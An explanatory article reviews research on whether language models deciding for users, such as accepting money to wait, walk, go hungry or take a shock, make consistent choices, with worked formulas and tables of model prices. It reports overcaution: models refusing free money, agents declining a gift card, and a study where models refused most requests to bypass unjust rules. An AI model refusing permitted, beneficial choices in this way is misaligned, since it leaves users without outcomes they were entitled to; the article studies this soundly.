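# Testing whether language models make consistent choices on a user's behalf

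## Choosing for someone else, and what consistency means

People increasingly use language models to make decisions for them as well as to answer questions, and researchers in economics and computer science have begun to test whether those decisions are consistent. Most of the decisions are small. For example, a user arrives for an appointment she has already paid for, and her phone shows an offer of €5 back if she waits an hour. She has nothing else on that day, and the waiting room has a bathroom and snacks. She leaves such decisions to an assistant, which here means a language model that decides for a user, and the assistant must accept or decline. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) put almost exactly this case to six models. The assistant can't simply calculate the answer, because whether €5 is enough depends on what the hour is worth to her, and she may never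 have told it.

Assistants already run errands of this kind. *Put Gemini to work for you*, a Google post from November 2026, describes how the writer's Gemini assistant phones two car dealerships to book a service appointment, helps to buy a phone charger and adds groceries to an order. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI announced a way for its agents to pay at checkout with the user's approval, at first for some subscribers in the United States. Travel firms have their own agents. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports on one that books trips, restaurants and concert tickets. However, DoorDash and Uber have so far seen relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

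### Preferences, prices and rules

A preference is a ranking. Someone prefers A to B if she would take A when she could have either. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In the textbook account, a consumer picks the option with the highest number among those she can afford, though the numbers need not correspond to anything in her head. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies this account to language models. For the user in the waiting room, the function can simply be the euros she receives minus eight for every hour she waits. Declining scores 0, so she accepts an offer of €10 for the hour, which scores 2, and declines an offer of €5, which scores −3.

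That function implies a price. Willingness to pay is the most money she would give up to obtain something, and the compensation she demands for a discomfort is the least she would accept to put up with it. At exactly those amounts, she is indifferent between taking the deal and refusing it. With the plain function, she would pay up to €8 to skip an hour's wait and would want at least €8 to sit through one. A more complicated function can make the two amounts differ. For a model, Cedro and colleagues estimate the "price of inconvenience", the reward at which the model accepts a given discomfort half of the time.

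Nobody can judge whether a yes or a no is correct without knowing the user, so testers check whether the answers obey certain rules. The least demanding is dominance, which requires choosing an option that is better in one respect and worse in none. Accepting €20 for waiting zero minutes dominates refusing it, provided the offer has no hidden catch. Monotonicity here means that more money should never make an offer less acceptable. An assistant that accepts €9 to wait an hour but refuses €10 for the same wait violates monotonicity, however much the user values an hour.

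Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose an assistant prefers a morning appointment to a noon one, noon to evening, and evening to morning, and will pay €1 of the user's money for each improvement. Starting with the morning slot, it buys the evening slot from a clinic for €1, then noon for another €1, then morning again for a third. The user ends up with the slot she started with and €3 less. Economists call this a money pump, and Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, cite it as the reason unstable choices are an economic liability.

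Invariance to description is the rule that rewording the options should not change the choice. Suppose a clinic could either charge €40 and refund €10 to patients who wait, or charge €30 and add €10 for patients who want to go in at once. Either way, waiting costs €30 and going in at once costs €40. An assistant that chooses to wait under the first description but to go in at once under the second shows a framing effect, which is a change in choice caused only by how the options are described.

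These rules rest on different assumptions. Transitivity follows from having any utility function. Dominance and monotonicity also assume that the user likes money and dislikes waiting, which is safe enough. Invariance requires the function to take outcomes as its input, and it is the hardest rule to test cleanly because rewording a question often adds information. If a tester changes "an appointment" to "an appointment with a doctor", a different answer may be sensible.

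### Why one prompt can give two answers

A language model does not store a yes or a no. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If "Yes" and "No" are the only replies with any real probability, the rule that Buchanan and Foster set out for the whole vocabulary reduces to

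P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_Yes − s_No)/τ))

where s stands for a score and τ for the temperature. Take a score of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". At temperature 1 the model accepts with probability 0.73, and if a tester asks five times, all five answers will agree only about one time in five. At temperature 0.1 the model accepts practically always. At temperature 10 the probability falls to 0.52, not far from a coin toss. The scores are the same throughout. Where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it draws each word of the reasoning in this way as well, so two runs can arrive at the answer by different routes.

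The formula is closely related to one in economics. Because people's choices vary, economists write utility as a systematic part plus a random part, U = V + ε, an approach called random utility theory. Buchanan and Foster prove that a model's draw has exactly this form, with the scores as V and the temperature setting the size of the random part. This also explains why it is sensible to take the amount accepted half the time as the model's price. P(Yes) equals one half when the two scores are equal, at any temperature, and equal scores correspond to indifference. A model that accepts €4 almost never, €8 about half the time and €12 nearly always therefore has a price near €8, with some noise around it.

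Having scores does not show that a model has preferences. The model produces a score for "Yes" after any prompt, so two prompts that describe the same offer each get their own score. The scores across many prompts may not all come from a single utility function. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the rules as restrictions to test, since the model's design does not guarantee them.

### Repeatable, coherent and faithful

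A model can be consistent in at least three ways, any of which may hold without the others. Repeatability means that it gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. Coherence means that its choices fit together, so that one set of values could produce them all. Fidelity means that its choices match what the particular user would want.

The user in the earlier example wants €8 for an hour's wait. Suppose an assistant always accepts any offer of €1 or more for that wait, however the question is worded. Its choices are repeatable, and they are coherent because a person who minded waiting very little would make the same ones. But they are wrong for this user, who is €7 worse off by her own valuation each time the assistant accepts €1.

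A second assistant's threshold averages €8 but varies from €2 to €20 depending on how the offer is worded. The average is exactly right, but it doesn't help her much, because errors in either direction leave her worse off. If the wording sets the threshold at €2, the assistant accepts €3 and costs her €5. If another wording sets it at €20, the assistant declines €15 and she misses a gain worth €7. The assistant might still be perfectly repeatable, giving the same reply to the same wording every time.

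Which assistant serves her better depends on the offers. If most fall between €1 and €8, the first assistant gets nearly all of them wrong and the second gets some right. If most fall between €8 and €20, the first does better. The first also has the advantage that its error is a single number, which one correct instruction might in principle fix, while the second has no fixed number to correct.

Both figures have rough counterparts among the models that Cedro and colleagues tested, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a price of €0.96 for the hour and stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version of the question, but not when the researchers translated it. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had a price of €7.95 with the basic prompt. Its price fell to €0.55 when the researchers asked for reasoning first and rose to €31.98 when the appointment was with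 a general practitioner. The rise to €31.98 is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because a patient may well want more money to put off seeing a doctor. Changing only the third person to the first person is a fairer test, and it lowered the price from €7.95 to €2.93.

Repeatability is the easiest of the three to obtain and the least informative to a user. Setting the temperature to 0 removes randomness from sampling, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer, but this does not help with the other two. While debugging, Cedro and colleagues came across an offer that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash switched from accepting to rejecting when a single blank space in the prompt was changed, even at temperature 0.

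General ability doesn't guarantee consistency, so Buchanan and Foster distinguish a capable model from a coherent one. Testers call a model capable when it finds the known answer to a question, but a choice between an hour and a sum of money has no known answer. A model can reason well about that choice and still reveal no stable preference.

Fidelity to a user's choices can be a problem because people break these consistency rules too. Reusens and colleagues list loss aversion, anchoring and framing effects among the well-known examples. An assistant that copied a user's every choice would copy her framing effects along with her tastes. Coherence tests can't determine whether she would want that or would prefer the choice she'd make after seeing both descriptions of the same options side by side.

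### Whose price the assistant uses

When an assistant accepts €5 for an hour's wait, the €5 may reflect the model's default when it knows nothing about the user, its estimate of what people in general want, or its estimate of what this user wants. A tester can measure these with different questions: "Do you accept?", "How much would most people want for an hour's wait?" and, after the model has seen some details of the user's life, "How much would she want?" The answers may differ. A model might estimate €12 for people in general and infer €8 for this user from her messages, yet accept €1 when the prompt doesn't specify which preference to follow.

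Tests with a bare prompt measure the model's default. The waiting-room prompt says that the user is free for the day and hardly anything else about her, so the price is the model's own only in the sense that no instruction determined it. Buchanan and Foster likewise study the choices that models make about financial risk when the instruction leaves the trade-off open. A default cannot by itself be unfaithful, even if it is low enough to look alarming, because faithfulness depends on what a particular user wants. A low price might suit some users, such as a student with a book who would be glad to get €1 for the hour.

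Reusens and colleagues note that a model never observes what a particular user prefers and has to infer it from proxies such as the prompt, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic details. They add that models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data where real people differ. If the average person wants at least €12 and this user would accept €8, an assistant that leans towards the average will decline a €10 offer that she would have taken.

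Users can give better instructions, up to a point, but Buchanan and Foster argue that a person who delegates cannot set out in advance her preferences for every decision that will come up. For example, the instruction in Google's post was to call the two nearest dealerships and find an early Friday appointment "over the next month or so". It left open whether an earlier Friday was worth a higher bill, and how much a shorter wait at the garage was worth. If the assistant neither asks about such gaps nor knows the user well, it falls back on the default.

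Companies have built in checks. Google designed Gemini to ask clarifying questions when an instruction is ambiguous and to seek confirmation or advance approval before it presses "Buy", and users can set a spending cap. A cap would not have protected the user in the waiting room, because accepting €1 for an hour of her time spends no money. A request for confirmation would have, but people find that check tiresome, and Google lets them switch it off for routine matters with a setting called "Always allow". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits they choose, so that the agent can handle more of them alone.

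## Finding the price at which a model accepts an inconvenience

To find a model's default price, testers make it many offers and look for the reward at which it starts accepting them. Cedro and colleagues did this with six models and four kinds of discomfort, including waiting for an appointment.

### Four discomforts and a ladder of rewards

In every prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an assistant whose user relied on it for decisions. They described a situation, made one offer and asked for only "Yes" or "No". In the waiting scenario, the user spends extra minutes in the waiting room. In the walking scenario, her appointment has moved to another part of the city and she can only get there on foot. In the hunger scenario, her food delivery is delayed when she has nothing to eat at home and the shops are closed until the next day. In the last scenario, a social science experiment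 pays her to take a painful but not dangerous electric shock. The researchers gave its strength as a percentage of her tolerance, with 100% as the point she said she would not want to go beyond.

The pain scenario builds on *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling and colleagues, 2024). That study gave models choices with simulated pain penalties or pleasure rewards, but no money, to see whether the models would decide as people do. Cedro and colleagues kept its 50% threshold and temperature setting of 1, and added a payment in euros, which made the threshold a price.

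The researchers first varied the reward and the size of the discomfort together, asking about each combination five times, to map where each model accepts. They then fixed the discomfort at 60 minutes of waiting, 5 km of walking, 60 minutes of hunger or a shock at 50% of tolerance, and varied only the reward, from €0.10 to €1,000. The 100 steps were on a logarithmic scale, so each offer was about 10% higher than the one before. This scale has as many offers between €0.10 and €1 as between €100 and €1,000, which is useful when a model's price could turn out to be cents or hundreds of euros. With five runs, each price is estimated from about 500 answers.

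The largest rewards on the ladder are a poor fit for the waiting and walking scenarios, where the reward is a refund of part of what the user has already paid. A refund of €1,000 implies that the appointment cost more than €1,000. A model that hesitates to postpone such an expensive appointment may be reacting to the appointment rather than the wait. This probably has little effect on the waiting prices below, since all six are under €12.

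### From yes-or-no answers to a price

Going up the ladder, a typical model refuses the low offers, gives mixed answers over a short stretch and then accepts. Cedro and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the answers, which is an S-shaped curve for the probability of a yes. If the curve uses the logarithm of the reward, it can be written as

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + (p/y)^b)

where y is the reward offered, p is the price and b sets how steeply the curve rises. When the reward equals the price, the fraction p/y is 1 and the probability is one half. Fitting the curve means choosing the p and b that make the observed answers most probable.

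Suppose a tester offers €1, €2, €4, €8, €16 and €32 for an hour's wait, five times each, and the model accepts 0, 0, 1, 4, 5 and 5 times. The model accepts €4 as often as it refuses €8, €2 as often as it refuses €16, and €1 as often as it refuses €32. Because of this symmetry, the estimated price is halfway between €4 and €8 on the logarithmic scale, at √(4 × 8) = €5.66. The best-fitting value of b is about 4.5, which gives a 17% chance of acceptance at €4 and 83% at €8, close to the observed 20% and 80%.

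Cedro and colleagues do not state whether they fitted the curve to the reward or to its logarithm. With the plain reward, the formula becomes P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(y − p))), and the same thirty answers give a price of about €6.18, which is 9% higher. This difference is small compared with the differences between models, but it could be larger for a model whose yeses and noes are mixed over a wide range of rewards.

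Because the model's answers involve chance, a second set of 500 would give a slightly different price. The researchers estimated this variation by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample at random from the existing answers, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and fitted the curve again. They repeated this 2,000 times and reported the average price and its standard deviation. GPT-4o's average price for an hour's wait was €5.32, with a standard deviation of €0.30.

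### Prices from a few cents to more than €1,000

The six models gave these prices, in euros:

| Model | 60 min wait | 5 km walk | 60 min hunger | 50% pain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 | 3.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 | 49.87 |
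| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | below 0.10 | above 1,000 | 252.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 | 19.23 |

Claude's price for an hour's wait is 55 times Gemini's. A user who switched from Claude to Gemini without saying anything about herself would go from an assistant that turns down €5 to one that accepts 50 cents. The prices for the shock differ even more. Llama, DeepSeek and Gemini accept it for between €1 and €2, while Mixtral refuses it for €1,000.

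The models also rank the discomforts differently. Claude has the highest price for hunger, but its price for the shock is under €5. GPT-4o's price for hunger is less than half of Claude's, and its price for the shock is about thirty times as high. No single correction, such as doubling every price, would make the two models' prices match.

These disagreements don't make any of the models incoherent, even if few people would choose a moderate shock over an hour of hunger. Each model has only one price for each discomfort, so its prices can hardly contradict one another. The study's stronger evidence of incoherence comes from other questions, including some in which models refused money that came with no downside for the user.

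Cedro and colleagues found that most models switched sharply from no to yes as the reward rose and seldom switched back, with exceptions that included Mixtral and Gemini on pain. The answers were therefore mostly monotonic, and a 50% point would mean little if they were not.

Cedro and colleagues see another sign of order in how similarly five of the six models price a 5 km walk and an hour's wait, as one might expect when the walk takes about an hour. They name GPT-4o as the exception. The agreement is fairly loose, though. GPT-4o has the widest gap in euros, but Gemini's gap is wider relative to the wait. Gemini's price for the walk is 13 times its price for the wait, while GPT-4o's is four times. Claude and Mixtral put a lower price on the walk than on the wait, which would suit a user who enjoys walking.

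The comparison between hunger and waiting is more impressive. Llama, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude all price an hour of hunger at between 3.3 and 4.7 times an hour in the waiting room, although their prices for the waiting room range from €0.96 to €11.09. Perhaps these models, which come from four companies, learned a similar idea from their training data of how much worse hunger is than waiting, but no common idea of what either is worth in euros. However, Gemini's ratio is about 11, and Mixtral accepts the hour of hunger for as little as €0.10.

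Llama's prices raise a different doubt, because the model may be responding to how the rewards are written and not to what an hour is worth. The prompt gives every reward as a number of euros and a number of cents, so offers below €1 begin with "0 euros". Llama's prices are both close to €1, at €0.96 for the wait and €1.07 for the shock, and it also accepts about €1 for waits of up to five hours. A tester could find out whether the zero matters by giving the same rewards in cents alone.

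### The same hour with newer models

The prices in the table come from the study's June 2025 preprint, which *Communications of the ACM* published in September 2026. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, October 2026) applied the method to five newer models. Both research groups are at the University of Antwerp, and the two papers share several authors. He and colleagues kept Cedro's waiting-room scenario and one-hour delay, but they told the model which country the user was in and offered between $1 and $25 in steps of 50 cents. They covered 193 countries and three wordings of the prompt. One wording required about 47,000 questions per model, which cost between $2 and $28.

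The price of the hour still varies among the newer models. Averaged over European countries and the three wordings, it was $6.30 for GLM-5.2, $6.60 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $8.80 for GPT-5.4 Mini, $18.50 for Mistral Large 3 and $20.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The highest is about three times the lowest, compared with 55 times among the older models. The spread is wider for African countries, where the averages run from $1.10 to $16.50. The ladder also limited the spread, because no price could be below $1 or above $25.

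Four of the companies appear in both studies, and their order has barely changed. In 2025 the models from Anthropic and Mistral had higher prices for the hour than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's had a higher price than DeepSeek's. For the newer models, the same is true on every continent. With four companies this could be a coincidence, especially since the newer models include small ones such as Haiku and Mini. If it isn't, something in the way each company trains its models carries over from one generation to the next.

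### How firm the prices are

The bootstrap standard deviations measure only how much a price varies because of random variation in a model's answers to one prompt. For the hour's wait, Llama and Gemini both have a standard deviation that rounds to 0.0, so it is under 5 cents. For Gemini, that could still be as much as a quarter of the price. Changing the wording can move a price much further than chance does. When Cedro and colleagues rewrote the waiting question in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, which is more than nine standard deviations.

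A price also leaves out the steepness of the curve, b, which makes a difference the user would notice. Two assistants could both have a price of €8 for the hour, as she wants, but respond differently to an offer of €16. With b at 4.5, as in the worked example, an assistant refuses that offer about 4% of the time; with b at 1, it refuses a third of the time. Cedro and colleagues singled out Gemini's answers about pain as noisy, yet Gemini's price for the shock, €1.86 with a standard deviation of €0.30, looks as reliable in the table as the others. Publishing b next to each price would have shown the difference.

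The measured price can also depend on the choice of ladder. Before their main experiment, He and colleagues tried six ladders between $1 and $25, with 20, 49 or 100 steps, spaced either evenly or logarithmically. For a user in Switzerland, DeepSeek V4 Pro's price stayed between $8.50 and $10.00 on all six. For a user in Afghanistan, Mistral Large 3's price was $12.30 on one ladder and above $25 on another. Each prompt contains a single offer, so the model could not have compared it with the rest of the ladder. The more likely cause is that Mistral's answers do not switch cleanly between refusing and accepting at one amount, in which case the 50% point depends on which amounts the tester tries.

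Some prices fall off the end of the ladder. Statisticians call such a value censored, meaning that the tester knows only that it lies below the lowest reward or above the highest. Mixtral has two censored prices, for hunger and for pain, and Cedro and colleagues entered them in its average as if they were exactly €0.10 and €1,000:

(7.95 + 2.84 + 0.10 + 1,000) / 4 = 252.72

Nearly all of Mixtral's average comes from the researchers' decision to stop at €1,000. If they had gone on to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused, its average would have been about €2,503. The cutoff also distorts the average price of the shock across the six models, which is €192.96 with Mixtral and €31.55 without it. The median is about €3.30, halfway between Gemini's price and Claude's, and would be the same if the researchers had tested higher amounts.

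Cedro and colleagues also report rankings, which are equally safe. Mixtral has by far the highest average price, but when the researchers rank the models within each scenario and average the ranks, it comes third, behind Claude and GPT-4o.

He and colleagues handled censored prices in the same way, and they acknowledge that the limits may distort their averages. With one of the three wordings, Mistral Large 3 reached the $25 limit for all 193 countries, so its real price for any of them could be $26 or $260. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit for most countries with that wording. The averages for both models are therefore probably too low.

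### What people want for an hour

Cedro et al. collected no answers from people, so the models' prices can be compared with one another but not with a correct figure. As a rough yardstick, transport economists value an hour of a person's time at about 25% of the after-tax wage, or about 50% in low- and middle-income countries, according to research cited by He et al. At 25%, GPT-4o's price of €5.32 would suit someone who takes home €21 an hour, and Claude's €11.09 would suit someone who takes home €44. The matching hourly wage is about €7 for DeepSeek's price, just under €4 for Llama's and €0.80 for Gemini's price of €0.20.

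By this measure, the lowest prices are too low for most people with a job in western Europe. The measure can show little else, because the percentages are averages, largely from studies of travel, and a user sitting comfortably on a free day might want less money than a commuter stuck in traffic. A user's wage also doesn't indicate how much she would want for an electric shock.

Some of the newer models do seem to set prices that follow national income. He and colleagues compared each model's prices with the average income in each country and found that differences in income accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but only about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. GLM-5.2's price averages $1.10 for African countries and $6.30 for European ones, so it could sell an hour of a well-paid Nairobi lawyer's time for little more than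 a dollar because of what other people in her country earn. He and colleagues take no position on whether it would be fairer for prices to follow national income or not.

In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) gave GPT-4o a survey of drivers from a 2001 study by other researchers, to compare its choices directly with people's. Respondents rank 13 ways of making the same trip, which differ in cost, time and whether there are trucks on the road. Yan and colleagues fitted a utility function to GPT-4o's rankings, with one weight for a minute and another for a dollar. The value of time is the minute weight divided by the dollar weight. If a minute on the road lowers utility by 0.2 and a dollar spent lowers it by 1.5, a minute is worth about 13 cents and an hour $8.

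GPT-4o's average was $7.92 an hour. The people in the 2001 study valued an hour at between $6.02 and $10.56 after adjustment for inflation, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the model is very similar to people. But part of the similarity comes from the prices on offer. In the original survey, the average price of saving an hour is $6.60. Yan and colleagues also ran versions with higher tolls, which raised the average to as much as $48.50. For a woman in her twenties who has a degree, earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business, their regression estimates that GPT-4o values her time at about $8 an hour with the original prices and about $43 with the highest ones. In all six versions, the value it gives her time is within roughly a fifth of the average price on offer.

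Yan and colleagues count this as another human trait, because people's valuations also rise when researchers offer them more expensive options. But they do not compare the size of the effect in people and in the model. The size matters because if an assistant values an hour at whatever the road operator charges to save one, it does not protect the user from high tolls. Cedro's method avoids the problem because the model sees only one offer at a time.

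GPT-4o's value of time also changed less with the driver's wage than people's does. When the wage rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value of time rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. It therefore fell from 45% of the wage to 18%, while the share for people in the 2001 study was between 14% and 26%. The gap between the model and people is widest for low earners. Yan, Liu and Yin later extended the work to three models.

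Researchers have made a similar comparison for parking, where drivers weigh the price of a space against its distance and the chance of finding it free. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, reports in *New Paper “Utilizing large language models to simulate parking search”* that language models reproduced realistic trade-offs among the three. Both this study and Yan's test whether models can stand in for travellers in simulations. For that purpose the models only need to resemble drivers in general, but an assistant that decides for one driver has to know what that driver would pay.

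The logistic method also works on people. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers slowed down a computer and offered participants money to put up with it. A curve fitted to their yes-or-no answers gave prices of $2.27, $4.07 and $4.44 a day for slowdowns of 10%, 20% and 30%. No group had more than 20 people. Because each point on the curve was a different person, the 50% point is the offer that half of the participants would take, which may not be any one person's price. When the researchers used a different kind of question to find what each person would want for a permanent slowdown, most amounts were fairly low but a few were very large. To check an assistant's fidelity to a user, a tester would have to make that user a full range of offers, as Cedro and colleagues did with each model, and compare her threshold with the one the assistant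 uses for her.

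## Extreme offers and refusals of free money

A tester who doesn't know the user's threshold can't easily fault a model's choice at a moderate price, because it might suit some users. Very large or very small offers are better tests because fewer preferences could explain a strange choice. Refusing money that comes without any wait, walk, hunger or pain violates dominance on its face, whoever the user is.

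Before estimating prices, Cedro and colleagues made maps that cover both extreme offers and free money, with the reward on the vertical axis and the discomfort, starting at zero, on the horizontal axis. Each point rests on only five answers, so patterns across a whole map are stronger evidence than any single point. A model that refuses an offer one time in five, for example, will still accept it five times in a row about a third of the time.

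### An hour for 20 cents, and a walk refused at €1,000

Llama and Gemini accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours, or 20 cents an hour for the longest wait. Cedro and colleagues give a more extreme example in their abstract, €1 for ten hours, but they don't name the model. The five-hour figure is better supported because it is the only one in their results section. In the pain scenario, Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly 67% of the maximum.

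None of these answers breaks a rule, but they don't represent users faithfully, because very few users would sell five hours for €1. The answers about shocks are odder. If the model accepts €1 for a shock at 10% and also for one at 60%, it treats the stronger shock as hardly worse than the weaker one. Yet a little above 67%, €1 is no longer enough. That would make sense if the model had learned something like "moderate pain is acceptable and severe pain is not" and gave little weight to the amount of money.

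Mixtral went to the other extreme. It refused every reward for every shock, including €1,000 for a shock at 10% of the user's tolerance. It also refused €1,000 for a 10 km walk, which is hard to reconcile with its price of €2.84 for 5 km. If both answers came from one utility function, the second 5 km would have to be more than 350 times as unpleasant as the first. That might be true for a user with a bad knee, but the prompt doesn't mention one. The amount itself may have caused the refusal, because some models turn down certain round sums, including €1,000, even when they accept less. Cedro and colleagues do not report whether Mixtral would have taken €900 for the same walk.

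### Money for nothing

All six models rejected or undervalued a free gain in at least one scenario. On the maps, a model accepts money for a small discomfort but abruptly becomes less willing when the discomfort drops to zero. In the abstract's example, a model refuses €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes.

Some of the offers with zero discomfort are less clear than others, because the researchers changed only the number in each prompt. In the waiting scenario, the user can delay her appointment, and if the model accepts, she will sit in a waiting room for 0 minutes. In the walking scenario, the appointment moves to another part of the city, 0 km away. A human assistant might reasonably suspect a typing error. The shock prompt makes more sense at zero because it defines 0% as a level at which the user feels no pain, though accepting still means signing her up for an experiment with electric shocks.

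When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, they often got replies such as "It is suspicious that we are offered money at no waiting time". These replies are only weak evidence that the models suspect a trick, because the models wrote them after answering, and a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, whether or not that reason influenced it.

### Why people turn down free money

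People refuse free money too. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. In one, a student assistant approached 200 strangers sitting alone on a university campus and told them he had chocolate-chip cookies left over from a meal with friends. He offered some of them a cookie and others $2 to eat one. The researchers excluded 18 people, half of them for dietary restrictions. Among the rest, 39.4% of those offered only a cookie ate it, compared with 20.5% of those also offered $2. Many who refused said they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

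Vonasch and his co-authors call such imagined drawbacks phantom costs. People expect the other side of a deal to look after its own interests, so when an offer is too generous and nobody explains why, they infer a hidden catch. One way to write this down is that someone accepts an offer if

(1 − q) × y > q × L

where y is the reward, q is the chance that the offer is a trick and L is the loss if it is. Suppose a trick would cost the user €500. If she is offered €20 and puts the chance of a trick at 1%, she expects to gain €19.80 and lose €5, so she accepts. If she is offered €1,000 and puts the chance at 70%, she expects to gain €300 and lose €350, so she refuses. Her choices look as if they violate monotonicity, but they are coherent once her suspicion is part of the calculation.

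People do behave roughly like this when the reward is a wage. In another experiment by Vonasch and colleagues, 898 participants imagined that they were construction workers who usually earned $15 an hour, and they rated their willingness to take a job at a randomly chosen wage. Willingness rose with the wage up to about $35 an hour and then declined. On a scale from −10 to 10, it averaged 4.09 at $15 and 0.58 at $960.

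Phantom costs would explain why a model hesitates at zero minutes in particular. A clinic that pays patients to wait an hour is probably running late, but it has no obvious reason to pay someone for going in on time. However, if €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes looks like a trick, €1,000 for waiting a few minutes should look nearly as suspicious, so a model with consistent suspicions would change its answers more gradually. On the maps, the models' willingness drops sharply only at zero.

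### Other reasons to refuse

A hidden drawback can also be innocent, such as the hassle of claiming the money. In *Leaving Money on the Table*, Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025) let people who completed a survey choose between a guaranteed $5 gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card and no payment. The first two options were worth the same on average, but more than twice as many people chose the lottery as the guaranteed card. Because most people dislike risk, the paper suggests that hassle was among the reasons they passed up the small, certain payment. An assistant might likewise decide that 10 cents isn't worth the user's attention, but hassle can't explain a refusal of €1,000.

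Caution about scams is a more promising explanation, and some newer models clearly show it. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven AI agents the details of a $5 prepaid card as a thank-you gift to spend however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three gave the money to charity, though a human completed the payment for one of them. An agent running MiniMax 2.5 decided the researchers were using a stolen card, and one running GPT 5.1 advised them to freeze the card. Other agents replied that they had no use for purchases, and Anthropic's browser extension cited a rule against typing card numbers into websites.

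This was a humorous paper for SIGBOVIK, a joke computer science conference, and it had about one trial per agent. The gift was for the agent, not a user, so refusing it didn't deprive anyone of anything they wanted. The paper is still a useful warning that a refusal can have many different causes. One agent, Claude Code, had access to the draft paper in its working folder and guessed that it was part of an experiment.

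Developers also train models to refuse requests that could hurt people, and Mixtral's refusal of every shock at any price looks like a result of such training. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that trained refusals can be insensitive to the details of a case. They asked 18 model configurations for help with getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule should not apply but still declined to help. A model could likewise recognize that the user won't feel a shock at 0% and still refuse because the offer is about electric shocks. This evidence is indirect because breaking rules differs from accepting pain. Reluctance about shocks also can't explain refusals in the waiting room.

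### Refusals at €10, €100 and €1,000

Cedro and colleagues found that some models suddenly refuse when the reward is exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. The pattern is clearest for DeepSeek in the waiting scenario and for Llama in the hunger scenario. On the maps, the refusals form horizontal lines across many different lengths of wait, so chance in five answers is unlikely to explain them.

These refusals violate monotonicity and are harder to excuse than refusals of free money. An assistant might accept €20 and refuse €1,000 because the larger offer seems suspicious, but €10 is no more suspicious than €9.50 or €10.50.

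Cedro and colleagues do not explain the pattern. One possible cause is the format of the offers, which give euros and cents separately. On a logarithmic ladder, powers of ten are almost the only rewards that end in "0 cents", while most others look like "9 euros and 12 cents". The models may be reacting to the zero rather than to the round sum. A tester could check this by offering €9, €11 and €20. If the model refuses those as well, the zero is the likely cause, but if it refuses only €10, the round number is more likely. The ladder that He and colleagues used for newer models suits this test because it rises in steps of 50 cents, so about half of its offers are whole dollars.

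The researchers' 100-step price ladder could miss these refusals. If its steps are exactly even, the offers go from €9.55 to €10.48, so the model is never offered €10 and the fitted curve looks smooth.

### When the model reasons first

Cedro and colleagues repeated the full map for the waiting scenario without the one-word limit. The model had to write out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

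The refusals of free money disappeared for DeepSeek and GPT-4o and became much less common for Llama, Mixtral and Claude. Cedro and colleagues do not list Gemini in either group. The refusals at round sums also became much rarer for DeepSeek and Mixtral. At the same time, the price of an hour's wait fell for every model (in euros):

| Model | One-word answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | below 0.10 |
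| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 10.50 |

The drops vary a lot in size. Mixtral's price fell by 93%, while Llama's and Claude's fell by less than the standard deviations of their prices, so either of those two drops could be chance. The prompt may contribute to the drops, because it gives a model that reasons in writing several reasons to wait, such as the user's free day and the snacks, and few reasons not to.

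Reasoning may therefore have reduced refusals of free money only by making models say yes more often, without helping them understand the offer any better. That could be the whole explanation for Mixtral, but not for Llama or Claude, whose prices hardly moved while their refusals of free money became much rarer. For those two models, reasoning seems to have helped specifically with offers of free money, perhaps because a model is less likely to refuse over a wait when it has just written that there is none.

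Cedro and colleagues could have checked this more directly by including offers that an assistant should always refuse. Their lowest reward was €0.10, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have passed every dominance test on the maps. An offer of €0 for an hour's wait would have exposed such a model.

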